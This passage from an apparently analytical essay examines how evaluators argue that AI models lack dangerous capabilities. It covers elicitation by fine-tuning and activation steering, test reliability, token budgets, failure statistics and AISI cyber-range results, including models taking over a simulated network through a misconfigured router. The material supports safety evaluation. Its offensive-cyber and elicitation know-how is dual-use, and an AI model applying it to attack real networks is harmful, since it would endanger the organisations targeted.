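An evaluator can also train the model on C and see whether T improves, as Jin and colleagues did with instruction following and mathematics. An improvement in T is hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning may have taught the model C or only brought out a latent capability. If C was latent, the premise that the model lacked it was false. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score.

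Early evidence of how much fine-tuning can change such scores came from Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and described performance on a task as a function of a checkpoint's pretraining loss L:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss below which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. Fine-tuning on the task itself raised E, so the score started to rise at weaker checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data raised E further. Some checkpoints that scored no better than guessing with a few examples in the prompt did better than guessing after fine-tuning.

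This shift was regular enough that Snell and colleagues could use fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models to predict when the larger models would start to succeed without fine-tuning. The predictions required models trained with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to succeed without fine-tuning on two of the four benchmarks, and about half on the other two.

The researchers say they don't know whether fine-tuning surfaces latent capabilities or speeds up a change that more training would have brought. They also didn't test the skills each task might require. Training a model on a task T would be a useful way to look for counterexamples if one also tested the suspected prerequisite C, because a model that learns T and still fails at C does not need C for T.

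Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, tried to bring out capabilities without any training. They ran a model on the same questions with two prompts, one that asked only for the answer and one that asked it to think step by step. The average difference in the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) gave them a direction, v. They translated v into the activations of a second model with a linear map, and added it at every layer while that model answered without any request to think step by step:

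h_new = h/‖h‖ + α v/‖v‖, rescaled to the length of h

Here h is the second model's own activation, ‖h‖ is its length, and α is the strength of the push. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

| Second model | Source of the direction | Answer only | Step-by-step prompt | Answer only, with the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 8.0 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
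| gemma-2-9B | gemma-2-2B | 3.5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| gemma-2-2B | gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

The middle row is the best evidence that the method brings out an ability the model already has. The direction came from gemma-2-2B, which solves only 8.9 per cent of the problems even when it thinks step by step, so the direction could hardly have supplied the ability to solve 26.4 per cent. That ability must already have been in gemma-2-9B. An evaluator who had tested gemma-2-9B only with the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that it could solve almost none of these problems.

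The last row is less informative. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their method can't introduce a capability that is absent from a model. That is plausible, but their evidence that gemma-2-2B lacks the capability is largely that neither prompting nor the method brought it out. A latent capability might also need something more complicated than a push in one direction, so although success shows that C was latent, C may be either latent or absent if the method fails. They consider their definitions incomplete, partly because step-by-step reasoning transferred poorly within the gemma-2 family while seemingly harder mathematical skills transferred within Qwen3.

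### Changing what the model learns first

To test for a prerequisite for learning, researchers can change the training data instead of just watching the order in which skills emerge. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, defined dependence by how much data it saves. Let N_j(D) be the amount of data from a collection D that a model needs to bring its loss on skill j down to a chosen level. With D_i and D_j as the data for skills i and j, they draw an arrow from i to j if

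N_j(D_i and D_j in equal parts) ≤ N_j(D_j)

One of their tests used puzzles made of statements such as "r is 1, y is not r, b is not y". The first skill is giving the value of the first variable in the chain, the second skill is giving the value of the second, and so on. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on equal parts of the first three skills. It reached the target loss on the third skill in 35.9 per cent fewer steps than a model trained on that skill alone. Only a third of its examples were of the third skill, so it needed about a fifth as many of them as the other model did.

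That fits the idea that the earlier variables have to be worked out first. But Chen and colleagues found a similar saving in addition, where a model learned to give the ones digit of a sum in 32 per cent fewer steps when half of its training was on the tens digit, even though the ones digit doesn't depend on the tens digit. Their definition therefore picks out skills that help a model learn, whether or not the model needs them. Under this definition, even the parts of a randomly split dataset count as prerequisites of one another. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that arrows connect some pairs of skills but not all. That rule makes their graphs more useful for choosing training data, but the remaining arrows still don't show that one skill is necessary for another.

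*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) changed the training order on a larger scale. A model with 254 million parameters was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of English text. Other models began with sorting and similar procedures, with artificial languages made of brackets, or directly with English. At the end of training, the model that began with proofs averaged 87.4 per cent on 17 simple language tasks from Liu and colleagues' set, compared with 80.3 for brackets, 77.3 for English alone and 76.8 for procedures.

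The model that began with logic reached an average of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model trained on English alone. (The English-only model must have slipped back afterwards, since it finished at 77.3.) That difference is much larger than the 2.5 billion tokens used for proofs, and the poor result for procedures suggests that not just any extra training would have the same effect. But each figure comes from a single run. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80 per cent, which may have favoured those models.

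Formal proofs seem to help, but the model trained without them still learned most of what the tests measured, so they are not a prerequisite for learning these tasks in general. Logic in a wider sense could still be one, because ordinary English contains plenty of reasoning. Testing that would require withholding C in every form and training on T long enough to distinguish slow learning from inability. Even then, the test would show only whether the model needs C to acquire T. Cheng and colleagues discarded the parts of the network that read and write logical symbols before the English training began, and they did not test whether the finished model could still do proofs.

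### Refuting a claim or only weakening it

For a claim that model M needs C to perform T, the possible results differ a good deal in force.

| Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| M does T after the complete removal of C, with no retraining that could have opened a new route | Refutes it |
| M does T, but may still have C in a suppressed form | Weakens it |
| After fine-tuning on T, M does T and still lacks C | Refutes it for the fine-tuned model, weakens it for the original |
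| A similar model trained from scratch without C does T | Refutes the rule that every model needs C, weakens the claim about M |
| M still fails at T when it gets the result of C | Leaves it open, because M lacks something else as well |
| M fails at T without C and succeeds when it gets the result of C | Supports it |

The last result is stronger evidence than a failure after removal alone. If the removal had also damaged another ability that T requires, supplying the result of C would not repair that damage, and the model would probably still fail. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed this last result, since they answered when given the abstract but not without it. Back-up routes are also less of a concern, because a model that had one would have used it before getting help. The model may still have a route that its prompt did not elicit, so the evaluator should try to elicit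 T as thoroughly without C as with it.

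## Judging whether a particular model lacks the prerequisite

Suppose an evaluator has good evidence that exploiting programs requires finding their flaws, and a model M has scored badly on a test of finding flaws. To conclude that M can't exploit programs, the evaluator still has to assume several things that the three-line inability argument leaves out. In full, the argument has five premises:

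1. T needs C by every route open to M.
2. The test measures C in M.
3. The evaluators fully elicited what M can do on the test.
4. M's score is below the level of C that T needs, by a sufficient margin.
5. All of this will still hold with the tools and attempts available when people use M.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give a similar list in *Safety Cases*. A red team (people who look for ways to cause harm) identifies strategies that users or the AI could use to cause a catastrophe, and designs proxy tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to be able to do. The model must fail the tasks even after fine-tuning, and must keep failing them if it learns or changes while in use. The red team must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model are, which Clymer and colleagues expect to be hard to show.

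The premises have to be true together. Goemans and colleagues treat the claims in their template as simply true or false, but suggest giving each one a probability. If five premises each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of one another, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all five, an evaluator would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each. (M may still be unable to do T if a premise is false, so these figures measure the strength of the argument, not the danger.)

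### Routes that nobody listed

Experiments that remove C from M, or give M the result that C would produce, are much more direct evidence about the first premise than other models' failures are. But even they only cover ways of doing the task that the evaluators thought of or that M happened to use.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found an unplanned route through its Zero Energy range, a simulated company network with strong security controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the range had no deliberately planted way in, but two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let them pass off their connections as coming from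 inside the network, so they could reach the protected systems without first breaking into the external hosts. Anyone who had listed breaking into those hosts as a prerequisite would have been wrong about this network. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, so the example is relevant beyond the simulation.

### What the test measures

Goemans and colleagues want performance on a proxy task to correlate with the capability it stands for. Evidence for that correlation usually comes from other models or from people, so to support the second premise, an evaluator also has to look at why M failed particular items.

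Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, cautions that this failure does not show the model is unable to attack operational technology, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

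Sometimes nobody has tested C in M at all, and the evaluator predicts the result from M's other scores. Correlations between models can be used for this, but they leave a wide range for any one model. Put both scores on a scale where the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If M scores x on one test and the correlation between the tests is r, then

predicted score on the other test = r x, with a 95 per cent range of ± 1.96 √(1 − r²)

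| Correlation | 95% range either side of the prediction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.73 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.97 | 0.48 |

The second row uses the median correlation between benchmarks in Epoch AI's data, which narrows the range by only about a third compared with knowing nothing about M. If M is one standard deviation below average on the first test, its predicted score on the second is 0.73 standard deviations below average, with a range from 2.07 below to 0.61 above. M then has about a 14 per cent chance of scoring above average on the second test, compared with 2 per cent if the correlation were 0.9.

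These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed, that the scatter is the same at every level, and that M comes from the same population as the other models. The last assumption may well fail for a new frontier model, so its range is probably wider. The same calculation applies to predicting T from C.

### Reliability depends on which models one compares

Part of any score is chance. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the models:

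reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is about what chance produces when a model passes half the items on a test of 100 independent items. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the test's reliability is 400/425, or 0.94. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability falls to 25/50, or 0.5, with the same error. A high published reliability calculated over models from several years therefore doesn't show that the test can distinguish between this year's frontier models.

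Low reliability also weakens correlations. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.85 if both tests have a reliability of 0.94, but as 0.45 if both have a reliability of 0.5. A researcher could easily miss a close relation between C and T by comparing only frontier models, or by giving a single model only one attempt at each item.

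The opposite mistake, concluding that M lacks a prerequisite it has, matters more for an inability claim. Suppose T needs a true score of 40 on the test of C, and M's true score is 45. With an error of 5 points, M has a 16 per cent chance of scoring below 40. One missing prerequisite is enough for the inability argument, so the risk of this mistake grows with the number of tests. If T has ten prerequisites and M is 5 points above the required level on each, M has an 82 per cent chance of failing at least one test by chance. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Picking the lowest of ten noisy scores would have much the same effect, even if unintended. An evaluator can guard against this by naming the decisive test beforehand, or by repeating any test that M fails.

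### More compute, higher scores

Only tests of M can show that the evaluators elicited its full ability, but experience with similar models helps them choose what to try. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for AI agents to learn which tools and prompts work, though they note that some people have reasons to keep their improvements private.

Evaluators can systematically vary how many tokens the model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with unusually large token budgets, and added AISI's existing results on two cyber tests. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Raising it from about 16 million to 30 million increased scores on the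 coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro by only 0.3 points.

To see if a curve has flattened by the time the budget runs out, they calculate

growth at the limit = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures growth as the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and classes growth below 1 as weak. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, growth was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens. According to the paper, a score is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops.

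A flat curve is better evidence, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten it. The success rate also depends on how the evaluator divides the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the budget over ten separate attempts raised the average success rate from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who tried only one arrangement could therefore have underestimated a model on one of the two benchmarks.

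AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many earlier models soon stopped improving as they used more tokens, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Small budgets were therefore reasonable for testing those models. From about November 2025, newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators who kept using small budgets would have underestimated these newer models.

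If M still fails after fine-tuning on the test task, that is mainly evidence that M can't learn the strategies in the training examples. Goemans and colleagues note that a model might be unable to learn the demonstrated method but still find a different one that works.

### No passes in 30 attempts

The fourth premise needs a threshold as well as a score. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to set the threshold by measuring how well attackers of different skill levels do without the model, using only internet search. They also recommend conservative thresholds, so that M stays below the dangerous level even if someone else draws more capability from it than the evaluators did, as a state might by training it on a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

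It isn't clear how large the margin should be. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If the threshold were 20 per cent, the model would score well below it with the smaller budget but might exceed it with the larger one.

A score of zero does not remove the problem. Suppose M makes 30 independent attempts at T and fails every time. If its true pass rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

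p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 30 failures don't rule out a pass rate of 9.5 per cent. A model with that rate would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ ≈ 0.63

Someone who gets a third as many attempts as the evaluator could therefore still be more likely than not to succeed. To be 95 per cent confident that ten attempts have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need about 584 attempts, all of them failures. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at that price 584 attempts would cost less than $6,000. At $168 each, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, they would cost about $98,000.

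But the attempts may not be independent. M might always succeed against 9.5 per cent of targets and never against the rest. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen target would then succeed only 9.5 per cent of the time, while ten attempts on different targets would still succeed 63 per cent of the time. The relevant figure depends on whether the attacker wants a particular victim or any victim. The evaluator can check whether success depends on the target by running the model several times on each of many targets.

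Other models' results can't take the place of these attempts, although they may make a success seem more or less likely beforehand.

### Conditions after release

Tests of M can show what it does with today's tools, but the fifth premise is a forecast. Users may build better scaffolds (the software that lets a model plan, run commands and keep notes), combine M with other models, or step in when it gets stuck. Falling prices also let more people afford large token budgets. If M's weights are downloadable, the premise has to cover more possibilities, because the developer can't withdraw the model once people have copies.

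A test can be easier or harder than real use. AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. If M fails under those conditions, it will probably fail against a defended network too, other things being equal. But M may fail with a simple scaffold and still succeed with a better one.

The December results illustrate both. AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved them. Yet the range had no human defenders, and the misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore a floor only for that network, and the models might do worse against a company with a competent security team.

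### The 32-step network attack

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each model had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens.

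It is tempting to conclude that Opus 4.6 lacks something the second half of the attack requires. The average doesn't show that. AISI describes its ranges as sequential chains, so suppose that a run ends at the first step the model fails. These three invented sets of ten runs all average 16 steps:

| Steps completed in the ten runs | Runs that got past step 16 | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
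| 16 in every run | 0 | One obstacle at step 17 |
| 4 in five runs, 28 in five runs | 5 | An obstacle at step 5 that the model gets past half the time, and another at step 29 |
| 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30 | 5 | Occasional errors anywhere in the chain |

An average of 16 across ten runs is compatible with anywhere from none to nine of them getting past step 16. There is good reason to look for a missing capability at step 17 only if none of them did, and even then the model may have run out of tokens.

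The third pattern can occur without a missing capability. If a model has the same chance p of doing each step, it completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average, which equals 16 when p is about 0.953. Such a model would finish about 22 per cent of its runs, but would still have a 9 per cent chance of finishing none out of ten. So the reported figures for Opus 4.6 don't rule out that it can do the whole attack. Ten failures alone are consistent with a completion rate of up to 26 per cent.

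Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten runs, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's lead comes largely from the runs it finished. Perhaps a difficult stretch somewhere after step 16 stops both models, and Mythos Preview sometimes gets through it. But this is a guess, since its unfinished runs could have ended anywhere. The difference in completions could also be luck. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, all three complete runs would have been Mythos Preview's about 11 per cent of the time.

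The token limit makes the claim about Opus 4.6 weaker still. In the data McFadyen and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 was one of three models, out of five, still making progress at 100 million tokens. No model AISI tested completed the range with a budget below 30 million, so an evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have wrongly concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress, by contrast, had flattened, and McFadyen and colleagues think this model had reached the limit of its capability. The plateau is somewhat better evidence that the model lacks something, though it doesn't identify what.

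By May, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18 per cent of the time. AISI has other reasons to think the newer one is stronger, such as its success on Cooling Tower. It concludes that capability can rise sharply between versions of the same model without a new release, so a claim that a model can't do something has to specify the checkpoint.

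A step-by-step record of each run would be much more useful than the averages. It would show where the run stopped, how many tokens were left, and what the model had tried. If Opus 4.6 always failed at the same step with plenty of tokens left, that step may well require a capability the model lacks. The evaluator could then supply the step's result, such as a password, and let the model continue from there.

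Restarting the model in the middle of the chain would also test the steps it never reached. If every run ends by step 16, the evaluators have no evidence on whether the model can do the remaining 16. It may be good at all of them, in which case someone who helped it past one obstacle might get a complete attack. Few people would expect that from an average of 16 steps out of 32.

### Screening many models or testing one

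Nobody can study every model this closely, so evaluators may screen models by their predicted scores to decide which ones to test. The formula for prediction error shows when this screening works. Suppose a model is dangerous if it scores at least two standard deviations above average on T. The table gives the chance that a model with a known score on C is dangerous.

| Score on C | Chance that it is dangerous, r = 0.73 | Chance that it is dangerous, r = 0.9 |
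|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| One standard deviation above average | 3% | 0.6% |
| Two standard deviations above average | 21% | 32% |

For an average model, a screen is quite strong evidence even with the lower correlation. It is far weaker for models near the top, which are the ones developers make difficult inability claims about. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the number of models. A 3 per cent risk may be acceptable for one model, but among a thousand such models about 30 would be dangerous.

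Governments already use, or have considered using, an even simpler screen based on the computing power that went into training a model. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines whether a model below such a threshold can match one above it by using more computing power when it runs. It estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more compute at run time to reach the same performance. Models with more training compute still scored higher for any given amount of run-time compute, so the screen remains somewhat useful. But the threshold has to be low enough to account for smaller models run with much more compute.

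AISI's results give some support to screening models with a test hard enough to separate them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates on AISI's expert-level puzzles of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Opus 4.7. At the time, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were the only models that had completed The Last Ones. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview passed more than 85 per cent of the easier apprentice-level puzzles but was broadly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so a screen using those puzzles would have shown little difference between the three.

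However, forecasts based on earlier models have done badly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate seemed robust, because leaving out any single model only moved it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded the trend. AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so an evaluator who had judged the newer models by Sol's failures would have been wrong.

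Those who demand evidence about the model itself are therefore right about frontier models. Cost is also less of a reason to rely on a screen when the tests are automated. AISI spent five months building and securing the Zero Energy range, but ten more runs on it at the median price would have cost less than $2,000. Cost is a stronger reason when the tests are trials with biologists or other experts.

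The demand can go too far, though, because a model at the floor on C can't provide much evidence about whether it needs C. Some of the case for the first premise therefore has to come from elsewhere. Results from other models also help in interpreting M's own failures. If the screen gives a model a 21 per cent chance of being dangerous, and poor elicitation would make a dangerous model fail the direct test one time in five, then a failure lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. For a model that started at 3 per cent, the same failure lowers it to about 0.6 per cent. An evaluator could reasonably stop testing the second model and keep testing the first.
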